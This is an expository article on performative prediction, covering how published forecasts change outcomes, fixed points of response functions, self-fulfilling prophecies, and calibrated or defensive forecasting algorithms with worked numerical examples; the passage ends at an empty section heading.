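# Calibrated forecasts that influence the outcomes they forecast

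## Calibration, and forecasts that change what they forecast

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to an event, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower will default. One day's weather cannot confirm or refute a 30% forecast, so people judge forecasters over many occasions. The most basic test is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of p happen a fraction p of the time.

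Calibration is straightforward for rain forecasts, because publishing them doesn't change the weather. But people act on many other forecasts in ways that change the outcome. A warning about a bank can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a school that learns that a student will probably drop out may pay for extra help. The probability of the event then depends partly on the published forecast, so it is no longer obvious what a correct forecast would be. Machine learning researchers have studied this problem since 2020 under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, explains that "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it refers to sentences that perform an action, such as "I promise", rather than only describing something.

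### Calibration and accuracy

Suppose a weather forecaster has the following record over 210 days.

| Forecast chance of rain | Days with that forecast | Days it rained | Share of days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The forecasts of 10%, 30% and 70% are calibrated. The forecasts of 90% are not: on those days the forecaster was too confident. (In a real record the shares would wobble around the forecasts by chance, so calibration is a claim about the long run.)

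Forecasts can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for particular groups. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 25 days in a coastal town, where it rains on 12 of them, and on 25 days in an inland town, where it rains on 3. The forecast matches the combined rate but is too low for the coastal town and too high for the inland one. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection as well as overall. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, writes the condition in a form that covers more than groups. Let x be what the forecaster knows about the case, p the forecast probability, and y 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Then the average of c(x, p)(y − p) must be close to zero for every test function c in the collection. A test that equals 1 on coastal days with a 30% forecast, and 0 on all other days,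 would detect the error in the example. How strict the condition is depends on which tests are in the collection.

Calibration also doesn't measure whether forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, which most users care about. Squared error, (y − p)², reflects both calibration and this separation. The forecaster in the table has a calibration fault and an average squared error of about 0.157. It rained on 67 of the 210 days, so a rival who published 32% every morning would be almost perfectly calibrated but less useful, with an average squared error of about 0.217.

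Squared error has a further property that makes it a good way to reward forecasters. If the event's true probability is q, the expected squared error of reporting p works out at

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), so the best report is p = q. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the logarithmic score as another example. This score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. All of this assumes that changing p does not change q. If publishing p changes q, then q(1 − q) changes too, and honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to give the best expected score.

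### The response function

The response function g(p) is the probability that the event happens once the forecaster has issued the forecast p. It describes only public forecasts, which can affect events. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) credit this category to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who in 1954 distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect on events.

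The function g is easiest to picture as a curve on a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal on the diagonal. The event happens more often than forecast where the curve is above the diagonal, and less often where it is below. A forecast p where the curve meets the diagonal, so that g(p) = p, is a fixed point, meaning that it is correct even after it has influenced the outcome.

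If the forecaster faces the same g every time, then when the forecast is p, the event happens a fraction g(p) of the time in the long run. The forecaster is therefore calibrated only if every number they publish is a fixed point of g.

The table below gives three response functions, one flat, one rising and one falling. Each entry is the probability of the event after the forecast on the left is published.

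| Forecast published | Rain tomorrow | Run on the bank | Jam on the main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 8% | 80% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 74% |
| 30% | 30% | 25% | 62% |
| 50% | 30% | 48% | 50% |
| 60% | 30% | 60% | 44% |
| 80% | 30% | 82% | 32% |
| 90% | 30% | 90% | 26% |
| 100% | 30% | 95% | 20% |

Rain has a flat response. The curve is a horizontal line at 30%, and it meets the diagonal once, at the true probability.

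Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes p, the probability of a run becomes g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which rises with p except for a negligible dip very close to zero. The function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the newspaper could publish any of these and be right.

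Traffic warnings usually have a falling response. If an app tells drivers that the main road will probably jam, some take another route and a jam becomes less likely. The column follows a made-up straight line, g(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, which crosses the diagonal at 50%, so a 50% warning diverts just enough drivers to leave a 50% chance of a jam.

All three curves happen to meet the diagonal. A curve with no jumps always does, while one with a jump can miss it.

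### What "self-fulfilling" means

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells a parable about the Last National Bank, a solvent bank in 1932. One Wednesday, its president arrives to find an unusual number of depositors queuing because of a rumour that the bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict (a flat response, in the terms used here).

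For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy is an initially false belief that becomes true because of the behaviour it provokes. Much of his essay concerns white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of union jobs, many Black workers had little choice but to take work during strikes, and the unionists then pointed to this as evidence. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along. A footnote adds the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail. In a 1963 example from the philosopher Roger Buck, which Harel quotes in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026), an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch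 their land to other uses, so the glut never arrives.

To apply both ideas to probabilities, let b be the probability of the event if nobody publishes a forecast. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it moves the probability from b towards the published number, and self-defeating if publishing it moves the probability away from that number. Suppose b is 10% for the bank. Publishing a forecast of 80% then raises the chance of a run to 82%, a numerical version of Merton's story. For the main road, suppose b is 80%. Publishing that figure, which would have been correct if kept private, lowers the chance of a jam to 32%, so the forecast is far too high.

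This definition keeps Merton's mechanism but drops the requirement that the belief be false at the start. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, also found that requirement awkward, because there is sometimes no fact beforehand about whether the belief is true. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, for example, there may be no answer to whether it was violent to begin with. Biggs relies instead on the counterfactual that the crowd would have dispersed had the police believed something else and held back. He also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the process and think the belief merely reflected reality. This condition helps explain why such beliefs persist, but the definition here omits it because a forecast moves the outcome just as far when everyone understands the process.

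Philosophers define this kind of prediction in slightly different ways. According to Harel, the most common account requires publication to change whether the prediction comes true. Matthew Kopec's 2011 version requires only that publication change the event's probability, which is closest to the usage here. Harel also requires that people react to a belief in the prediction's content. If a scientist predicts how many newspaper stories there will be about scientific articles, and editors cover the prediction because the scientist is famous, the extra stories may make it true without anyone having believed it. Harel considers this a different phenomenon, but the distinction doesn't matter for calibration, since g(p) is the resulting probability however the prediction influences the event.

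Two other uses of "self-fulfilling" cause more trouble because they appear in papers on this subject. Some writers apply the word to any fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues define the two terms as equivalent, and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also uses "self-fulfilling" for answers that come true once announced. But a fixed point need not be self-fulfilling in Merton's sense. In the flat response, a forecast of 30% rain is a fixed point, yet it had no effect on the weather. Publication changed nothing if the fixed point equals b, but if the fixed point differs from b, publication moved the probability all the way from b to the published number. A self-fulfilling forecast also need not be a fixed point. With b at 10%, publishing a 30% forecast for the bank run raises the chance to about 25%, which is closer to the forecast but still below it.

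The remaining use, from medicine, concerns ranking. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call a model self-fulfilling if it distinguishes patients with the outcome from patients without it at least as well after deployment as before. They measure this by the AUC, which for survival is the chance that the model gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. In their example, a hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer starts using a survival model to reserve it for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping.

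Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two groups are equally large and that, with everyone treated, 70% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survive six months. The model forecasts exactly these rates. After the change, the fast-growing group's survival drops to 20%. The AUC rises from about 0.65 to 0.75, so the model counts as self-fulfilling in the medical sense. But its forecast of 40% was right before the hospital acted on it and is now wrong by 20 points, which makes that forecast self-defeating under the definition above. Good ranking is very weak evidence of good calibration, so the reader of a paper on "self-fulfilling" models has to check whether the term refers to ranking or to calibration.

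### Changed outcomes, changed features and outside causes

So far g has depended on the forecast alone. Most predictive models forecast each person's outcome from that person's features x, and the response to a forecast may differ between people, so the response function becomes g(x, p). Calibration then constrains only the average outcome among people given the same forecast. If a school's model gives two students a 60% chance of graduating, and the help that follows brings one to 80% while the other stays at 40%, the 60% is still calibrated across the pair. Multicalibration would reveal the difference, provided the collection includes a test that distinguishes the two students.

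Writing the response as g(x, p) assumes that the forecast changes the outcome but not x. Kim and Perdomo (2022) named this case outcome performativity in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, and their main example is graduation. A student's risk score can affect whether the school steps in, but it cannot change last year's test results. The assumption also makes each response local, so what happens to a student depends on that student's own forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that schools have limited budgets, so help for one student may mean less for another, and the model ignores this.

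Outcome performativity covers only some of the ways a lending model can affect applicants. A bank that forecasts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This is outcome performativity because the applicant's record, x, stays the same. But applicants who learn how the model works may also rearrange their finances to get a better score, for instance by changing their payment patterns. This changes x, perhaps without changing their ability to repay. Researchers call this strategic classification, and Kim and Perdomo state that their framework does not capture it. The broader framework of performative prediction does, by letting the whole distribution of features and outcomes depend on the model in use.

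Outcomes can also change independently of the forecasts. If a recession raises defaults across the board, the bank's model will lose its calibration whether or not anyone ever saw its forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that data drift for many reasons and that performative prediction deals with only one, the effect of deploying the model. After a recession, the bank can refit its model to the new data and expect an improvement. But if the forecasts caused the change, the refitted model will produce new forecasts, which may move the outcomes again.

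In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from such effects that accurate economic forecasting was impossible in principle. The fixed points in the table above suggest that he was too pessimistic, at least for someone who knows g. But a newspaper would be calibrated whether it published 10% or 90% for every bank like the one in the example, and far more banks would fail if it published 90%. Can a forecast be calibrated after its own effect, and is that enough?

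## When a published forecast can still be correct

Morgenstern was pessimistic because he saw an endless regress. If a forecaster adjusts a forecast to allow for people's reactions, people will react to the adjusted forecast, which will then need adjusting too. On the main road from the earlier table, publishing an 80% chance of a jam would lower the chance to 32%. Publishing 32% would bring drivers back and raise it to about 61%, and publishing that figure would lower it to about 44%, so each corrected forecast would be wrong once published.

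Grunberg and Modigliani published an answer to Morgenstern in 1954, as did the political scientist Herbert Simon, who had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek. They asked whether some number needs no correction, instead of following the corrections. In the main road example, that number is 50%. Both papers contain a proof that such a number exists under assumptions that look mild.

### The 1954 proofs

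*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes Grunberg and Modigliani's model of a commodity's price. Suppliers base their price expectations partly on a public forecast P, and their decisions produce a market price R(P). The public forecast is correct if R(P) = P. A correct public forecast usually differs from the correct private forecast, which is the price that would result if suppliers heard no forecast. R has the same role as g, with a price in place of a probability.

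Simon studied forecasts of a candidate's share of the vote. A forecast can produce a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the predicted winner, or an underdog effect, in which they move towards the predicted loser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate would win 52% of the vote without a published forecast. If each point above 50% in the published forecast adds 0.4 points to the candidate's share, publishing 52% produces a result of 52.8%, and the correct public forecast is about 53.3%. If each point above 50% instead reduces the candidate's share by two points, publishing 52% produces a result of 48%, so the candidate loses despite being forecast to win. Publishing about 50.7% would still be correct, because it produces that same result and the candidate wins.

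The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* found a bandwagon effect and no underdog effect. Voters who learned that a party was gaining in the polls became more likely to vote for it. A bandwagon effect can even make a forecast come true when it would almost certainly have been wrong if kept private. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of about 0.1%. But if an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him, and his chance rises to about 99.9%.

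For a single probability, a fixed point exists whenever g is continuous. Let h(p) = g(p) − p, the height of the response curve above the diagonal. Since g(p) always lies between 0 and 1, h(0) = g(0) is at least zero and h(1) = g(1) − 1 is at most zero. Because g is continuous, h is too, so h must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1. At that point g(p) = p. The proof doesn't depend on how strongly people react, or in which direction. For a price, the proof also requires finite lower and upper bounds, which Harel lists among the theorem's assumptions. Probabilities have these bounds automatically.

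Many forecasts cover more than two outcomes. A forecast for a three-candidate race is a list of three probabilities that add up to 1. Each list corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certain victory for a different candidate. The response function maps each point in the triangle to a point in the same triangle. The argument about crossing a diagonal no longer works, because a point in a triangle can move in many directions. The 1954 papers used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which shows that every continuous function from such a set to itself has at least one fixed point, however many outcomes there are.

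### Reaching a fixed point by repeated updating

The philosopher Roger Buck accepted the theorem in 1963 and concluded that people's reactions pose no special problem for forecasting. But he explained the result differently, arguing that if a forecaster keeps correcting the forecast for people's reactions, and the corrections converge, the forecast will eventually be correct. In their reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. Their theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists, whether or not repeated corrections would reach it.

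A theorem by Stefan Banach gives a condition under which Buck's procedure does work. The condition is that changing the forecast by any amount changes the probability of the event by at most L times that amount, for some constant L below 1. For a smooth curve, this means that the slope stays between −L and L. There can then be only one fixed point. If there were two, p and q, then g(p) and g(q) would be as far apart as p and q, but the condition requires them to be closer. Each update also multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most L. The curve for the main road has a slope of −0.6, so the regress that looked endless runs 80%, 32%, 61%, 44%, 54%, 48% and converges to 50%.

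In the bank run example, by contrast, the newspaper's response curve, from Oesterheld and colleagues, has slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 at its fixed points of 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the newspaper covers a long series of similar banks and each time publishes the rate of runs that its previous forecast produced. The table shows the forecasts of two such newspapers, one starting at 55% and the other at 65%.

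| Updates made | Starting at 55% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 52.3% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 68.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 70.3% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 88.7% |

Close to a fixed point, each update multiplies the error by roughly the slope. Near 60%, the error therefore grows by more than a fifth with each update, while near 10% it shrinks to two fifths of its previous size and near 90% to about two thirds. A newspaper that published exactly 60% would be right and have no reason to change its forecast. If it started anywhere else, its forecasts would move away from 60%, and the starting point would determine whether the banks ended up with a 10% or a 90% chance of a run.

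Halving the range is more reliable than updating, provided the forecaster can try out forecasts. If the newspaper publishes 50%, a run follows about 48% of the time, so the curve is below the diagonal there. The curve is above the diagonal at 0%, so it must cross somewhere between the two. A forecast of 25% produces runs about 20% of the time, and one of 12.5% produces them about 11% of the time, so both forecasts are too high. A forecast of 6.25% produces runs about 9% of the time, so it is too low. After four trials, the newspaper has located a fixed point between 6.25% and 12.5%. This method works for any continuous curve, however steep.

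### When the response jumps

All of these guarantees require g to be continuous, or to satisfy Banach's stronger condition. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij) gives an epidemic example where g is not continuous. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of an epidemic is above 1/2, and otherwise do nothing. Distancing always prevents the epidemic, and without it the epidemic always happens. So g(p) = 1 when p is at most 1/2, and g(p) = 0 when p is higher.

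No single number is correct here. The epidemic is certain after any forecast up to 50% and impossible after any higher one, so the forecast is always wrong by at least 50 points. Boeken and colleagues call this the prophet's dilemma. Repeatedly updating the forecast makes it alternate between 0% and 100%, and repeatedly halving the range leads to 50%, where the outcome jumps and the forecast is still wrong. A forecaster who mixes numbers just above and just below 50% can do better.

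An opponent who wants to embarrass the forecaster can produce the same curve by causing the event whenever the forecast is 50% or less and preventing it otherwise. Grunberg and Modigliani conceded that a correct public forecast is impossible in such a contest, which they compared to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first. They thought such contests had little practical importance, but Harel is less sure of that. If an official sets the price of wheat using a forecast of supply, growers who want a higher price may produce less than the forecast, accepting a loss this year to discredit the official. Harel considers this a plausible explanation for some shortages under price controls, but admits that it would be hard to verify because firms would hide what they were doing.

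A jump can remove the fixed point only if the curve drops from above the diagonal to below it. Suppose depositors all panic at the same cut-off, so that the chance of a run is 5% after any forecast below 50% and 95% after any other. Both 5% and 95% are then fixed points. A response that never falls as p rises always has a fixed point, with or without jumps. To see this, let s be the least upper bound of the forecasts p for which g(p) ≥ p. For each of these, g(s) ≥ g(p) ≥ p, so g(s) ≥ s. Applying g to both sides gives g(g(s)) ≥ g(s), so g(s) is one of those forecasts and cannot exceed s. Hence g(s) = s. The dispute about continuity therefore matters mainly for traffic jams, epidemics and other cases in which a higher forecast makes the event less likely.

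That dispute began in 1982, when the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because vote shares are not continuous. In a town with ten voters, for example, a candidate can get 40% or 50% but not 42%. Two philosophers, Øfsti and Østerberg, added that voters treat a forecast of 42.8752% as 43%, so their response changes in steps. The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the first objection in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, writing that the theorem cannot apply to discrete systems such as choices. In *Spurious Mathematical Modelling* (1984), Aubert also criticized mathematical modelling more broadly, attributing its popularity partly to the prestige of mathematics. Simon replied to Aubert in 1982 and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

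The objection is correct about vote shares, but it matters little in a large electorate. If a smooth curve describes how the vote responds to a forecast, apart from rounding to whole votes, then publishing the curve's fixed point gives a result within half a vote of the forecast. Half a vote is five percentage points with ten voters and a negligible share with ten million. Rounding by readers also adds little error unless the curve is very steep. The objection does not apply to probabilities, because the probability that a voter chooses one of two candidates can be any number from 0 to 1, even in a town of ten, although the choice itself is discrete.

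Cut-offs that many people share are a bigger problem, because they don't average out. The sociologist Richard Henshel made this point in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem* (1995). He observed that retailers charge $39.99 instead of $40, presumably because demand drops suddenly at $40. He suggested that the theorem might be logically valid but apply to nothing.

A published forecast can still be correct when each response is all-or-nothing, because individual cut-offs often differ. In Palacio-Vera's model, each person makes a yes-or-no choice and switches at a personal cut-off. If the cut-offs are well spread out, each extra point on a traffic forecast diverts a few more drivers, and the total response is close to smooth. Variation over time has the same effect. Suppose the policy makers' cut-off varies between outbreaks and is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to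 60%. Then g, the share of outbreaks that become epidemics, falls in a straight line from 1 at a forecast of 40% to 0 at a forecast of 60%. A forecast of 50% is correct, because half of the outbreaks given that forecast become epidemics. Repeatedly replacing a nearby forecast with the resulting share would still not lead to 50%, because the slope of g is −5. A forecaster who began at 51% would go to 45%, then 75%, then 0%, then 100%.

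So continuity is a reasonable assumption for crowds and for decision makers whose cut-offs vary, but a poor one for an agency that announces a threshold and sticks to it. Markets are harder to judge. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

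### What the forecaster has to know

Even where a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani thought this added little difficulty. They argued that private forecasting already requires knowing how people form expectations and act on them, and that this knowledge is enough to work out how people will react to a public forecast. They concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting are those of private forecasting.

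This argument works for a forecaster who has a full causal model of the market. But people can also forecast well by extrapolating from past data. A model fitted to traffic records from before anyone published forecasts may predict jams accurately but contain no information about how drivers would respond to a warning.

The forecaster also needs to know how far people believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera stresses. Suppose only half of the drivers on the main road trust the app, which halves the effect of a warning and makes the response g(p) = 0.8 − 0.3p. The correct forecast is now about 62%. If the app still published 50%, which would be correct if everyone believed it, there would be jams on 65% of those days. Small errors can also have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 extension by the economist Rothschild, in which suppliers respond to expected prices and the market price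 swings up and down. The swings die away if the public forecast is perfect and the market is locally stable, but the price never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is imperfect.

In Palacio-Vera's model, this requirement may be less demanding in some settings. People in the model revise their expectations after each mistake. The two main types are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (like drivers avoiding a jam), and "trackers", who do the same (like depositors in a bank run). When hermits make up a large enough part of the group, the equilibrium doesn't depend on what people initially expect. A correct public forecast is then possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe the public forecast. When everyone is a tracker, a public forecast can be correct even if no private forecast could be, but only if the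 public fully believes it.

Some reactions may be impossible to foresee. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents one that can. Harel accepts that inventions also make private forecasts wrong, but argues that public forecasts can prompt inventions that nobody would otherwise have attempted. A probabilistic forecaster could in principle allow for this by estimating how often such efforts succeed, though for asteroids there is very little data to base an estimate on.

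A good record doesn't necessarily show that the forecaster's theory is right, either. In Kopec's example, an analyst predicts that candidate X will win because of a theory that voter A supports X. There are three voters, and without an announcement each of them tosses a coin. X wins with probability 3/4 if the theory is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win is three times as likely if the theory is true. If announcing the prediction makes voter B support X outright, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and a win is only twice as likely if the theory is true. Other reactions to the announcement can raise the ratio to 4 or lower it to 3/4, and at 3/4 a successful prediction counts against the theory that produced it. An analyst who ignores the effect of publication may therefore misjudge how far a correct forecast supports the theory.

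The remaining option is to learn g by publishing forecasts and watching what happens. Perdomo treats it as normal that the forecaster doesn't know the response in advance and sees only the outcomes that follow the forecasts actually issued. He also points out that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find it. Repeatedly halving the range works for a single continuous curve, but each trial requires estimating a frequency. Measuring one to within five percentage points takes about 400 comparable events, so the four trials in the bank example would need at least 1,600, and more where the curve runs close to the diagonal. A navigation app that covers hundreds of similar junctions could collect that many in a week, while a country that holds a general election every four years would need 6,400 years.

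## Randomised forecasts that stay calibrated under any response

Repeatedly halving the range works only if the response curve is continuous and stays the same over thousands of comparable events. In the threshold epidemic, where policy makers impose distancing after any forecast above 50%, no number would be a correct forecast. Statisticians met this obstacle in the 1980s, when they asked whether any forecasting method could guarantee calibration whatever happened. No fixed rule can, but forecasters can get close if they randomise or accept a slightly weaker test of calibration. Neither approach requires a fixed point or any knowledge of g.

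### Why every fixed rule can fail

The question came from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for every possible sequence of wet and dry days, and updates them as the days go by. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that such a forecaster must expect to be calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any choice of starting probabilities would give calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence, but he did not rule it out. Oakes showed that none would, with a one-page proof in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985).

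The proof uses a response function with no fixed point, which means that no forecast equals the chance of rain that follows it. Suppose the chance of rain is p + 1/2 after a forecast p of up to 1/2, and 1 − p after any higher forecast. It then rains on 70% of the days with a 20% forecast and on 20% of the days with an 80% forecast. The proof also applies to real weather, which ignores forecasts. A fixed rule calculates each forecast from the past record, so one of the sequences that the rule might be given has exactly these probabilities.

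In Dawid's own, simpler counterexample, also from 1985, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. This has the same structure as the threshold epidemic, except at exactly 50%. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the argument back at least to Putnam in 1963.

### Randomising, and why it isn't enough for public forecasts

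Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against Nature. They confirmed that Nature can always prevent a forecaster who cannot randomise from being calibrated. But a forecaster who draws each forecast at random, with probabilities that depend on the record so far, can bring the forecasts and the observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever Nature does.

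Hart (2015) outlines a short proof in a set of lecture slides. He allows only forecasts on a fine grid, such as whole percentages, and fixes the number of days, so that the game between the forecaster and Nature is finite. A forecaster who knew how Nature chose the weather could easily be calibrated by publishing each day's true chance of rain, rounded to the grid. By the minimax theorem of game theory, if one player of such a game has a good reply to every strategy of the other, that player also has a single randomised strategy that does well against all of them.

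This result assumes that Nature sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes this as the usual set-up. Vovk and Shafer likewise treat randomising as a way to conceal each forecast until after the outcome. Assuming concealment is reasonable for rain, but a public forecast affects the outcome because people see it first.

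Hart's proof fails at its first step if people respond to the published number. Knowing Nature's strategy then means knowing g, and in the threshold epidemic no forecast p equals g(p). Suppose a health agency tosses a coin each time to choose between 40% and 60%. An epidemic follows every forecast of 40% and no forecast of 60%, so the agency is wrong by 60 points either way. If the policy makers had to decide before the coin toss, epidemics would be equally common after both forecasts, and the agency could choose its probabilities to match. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* notes in a footnote that randomising makes no difference if Nature responds to the forecast issued each day.

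Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call forecasts "leaky" if the other player sees them before acting. No method can guarantee ordinary calibration with leaky forecasts, so Foster and Hart relax the definition. Ordinary calibration assesses forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% separately. In their example, it rains on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99% and on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01%. Each forecast is badly wrong, but across all 300 days it rains on 90, or exactly 30%. Smooth calibration pools nearby forecasts, giving less weight to those further away.

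Under the relaxed definition, the agency can stay calibrated in the threshold epidemic by alternating between forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01%. Every second outbreak then becomes an epidemic, and all the forecasts are close to 50%. This method works only against that one response, but Foster and Hart proved that a deterministic method can guarantee smooth calibration against every response, even if people see each forecast before they act.

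### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, found a simple method of this kind by imagining a sceptic who bets against the forecaster. After a forecast p, the sceptic can trade contracts at price p that pay y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Each contract bought therefore earns y − p. Before each forecast, the sceptic announces a function S(p), the number of contracts to buy at each possible price. If S(p) is negative, the sceptic sells contracts instead.

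If S is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent the sceptic from making money in that round. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster publishes 1, and the sceptic buys contracts that cannot pay more than they cost. If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster publishes 0, and the sceptic sells contracts at a price of 0. Otherwise S is zero at some price, and the forecaster publishes that price, so the sceptic doesn't bet. This requires no assumption about how the outcome comes about.

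The remaining step is to choose a sceptic whose failure to make money implies calibration. The K29 algorithm uses a sceptic whose bets exploit the forecaster's past errors. In round t, with features xₜ, the version in Perdomo's paper works as follows.

1. Add up the past errors, weighting each by its similarity to the present case: S(p) = Σ k((xₜ, p), (xᵢ, pᵢ))(yᵢ − pᵢ), where the sum covers all earlier rounds i.
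2. If S(1) ≥ 0, publish 1. Otherwise, if S(0) ≤ 0, publish 0.
3. In all other cases, find a p with S(p) = 0 by repeatedly halving the range, and publish it.

The function k, known as a kernel, measures how similar two cases are. Vovk and colleagues used a bell-shaped kernel, exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²), which gives weight mainly to past forecasts close to p. S(p) is then positive if the event happened more often than forecast when the forecast was near p. The algorithm looks for a value of p where the errors of past forecasts near p cancel out.

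Step 3 always succeeds because S is positive at 0, negative at 1 and continuous in between. The continuity comes from the kernel, which the forecaster chooses, so it holds even if the response g jumps. The halving also requires only calculation, whereas each trial on real banks in the previous section needed hundreds of events.

### Six rounds of the threshold epidemic

The kernel 1 + pp′, where p′ is a past forecast, makes the calculation simple enough to follow by hand. With this kernel, S(p) = A + Bp, where A is the sum of past errors and B is the sum of past errors each multiplied by its forecast. The table shows the first six rounds against the threshold epidemic, with 1 for an epidemic and 0 for none.

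| Round | S(p) | Forecast | Outcome | Error, y − p | A² + B² afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 − p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 − p | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| 5 | −2p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 − 2p | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.31 |

There are no errors to correct in round 1, so S is zero everywhere and step 2 gives a forecast of 1. The policy makers impose distancing and there is no epidemic. S is now negative everywhere, so the algorithm publishes 0, the policy makers do nothing and an epidemic follows. S first changes sign between 0 and 1 in round 6, at 0.5.

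The first five forecasts are as wrong as possible. The next five are about 86%, 26%, 60%, 29% and 61%, and the swings keep narrowing. After 10,000 rounds, successive forecasts are a little over one percentage point apart, on either side of 50%. The algorithm ends up using roughly the same strategy as the agency that alternated between 49.99% and 50.01%, without any information about the policy makers' threshold.

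The last column of the table explains why the errors stay under control. A round with forecast p and outcome y adds y − p to A and p(y − p) to B. Multiplying out the squares gives

new (A² + B²) = old (A² + B²) + 2(y − p)S(p) + (1 + p²)(y − p)².

The algorithm chooses p so that the middle term is never positive, whichever outcome follows. The last term is at most 2. After T rounds, A² + B² is therefore at most 2T, so neither A nor B can exceed √(2T) in size. Dividing these sums of errors by T gives an average error of at most √(2/T), which shrinks toward zero as T grows. After 10,000 rounds it is at most about 1.4 percentage points.

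The same argument works for any kernel that is continuous in the forecast. Each kernel corresponds to a list of test functions c(x, p) (1 and p in this example). The algorithm keeps the sum of c(x, p)(y − p) small for every function on the list and for weighted combinations of them. This is the form of multicalibration that Perdomo uses. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses every outcome after seeing the forecast.

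### How much the tests matter

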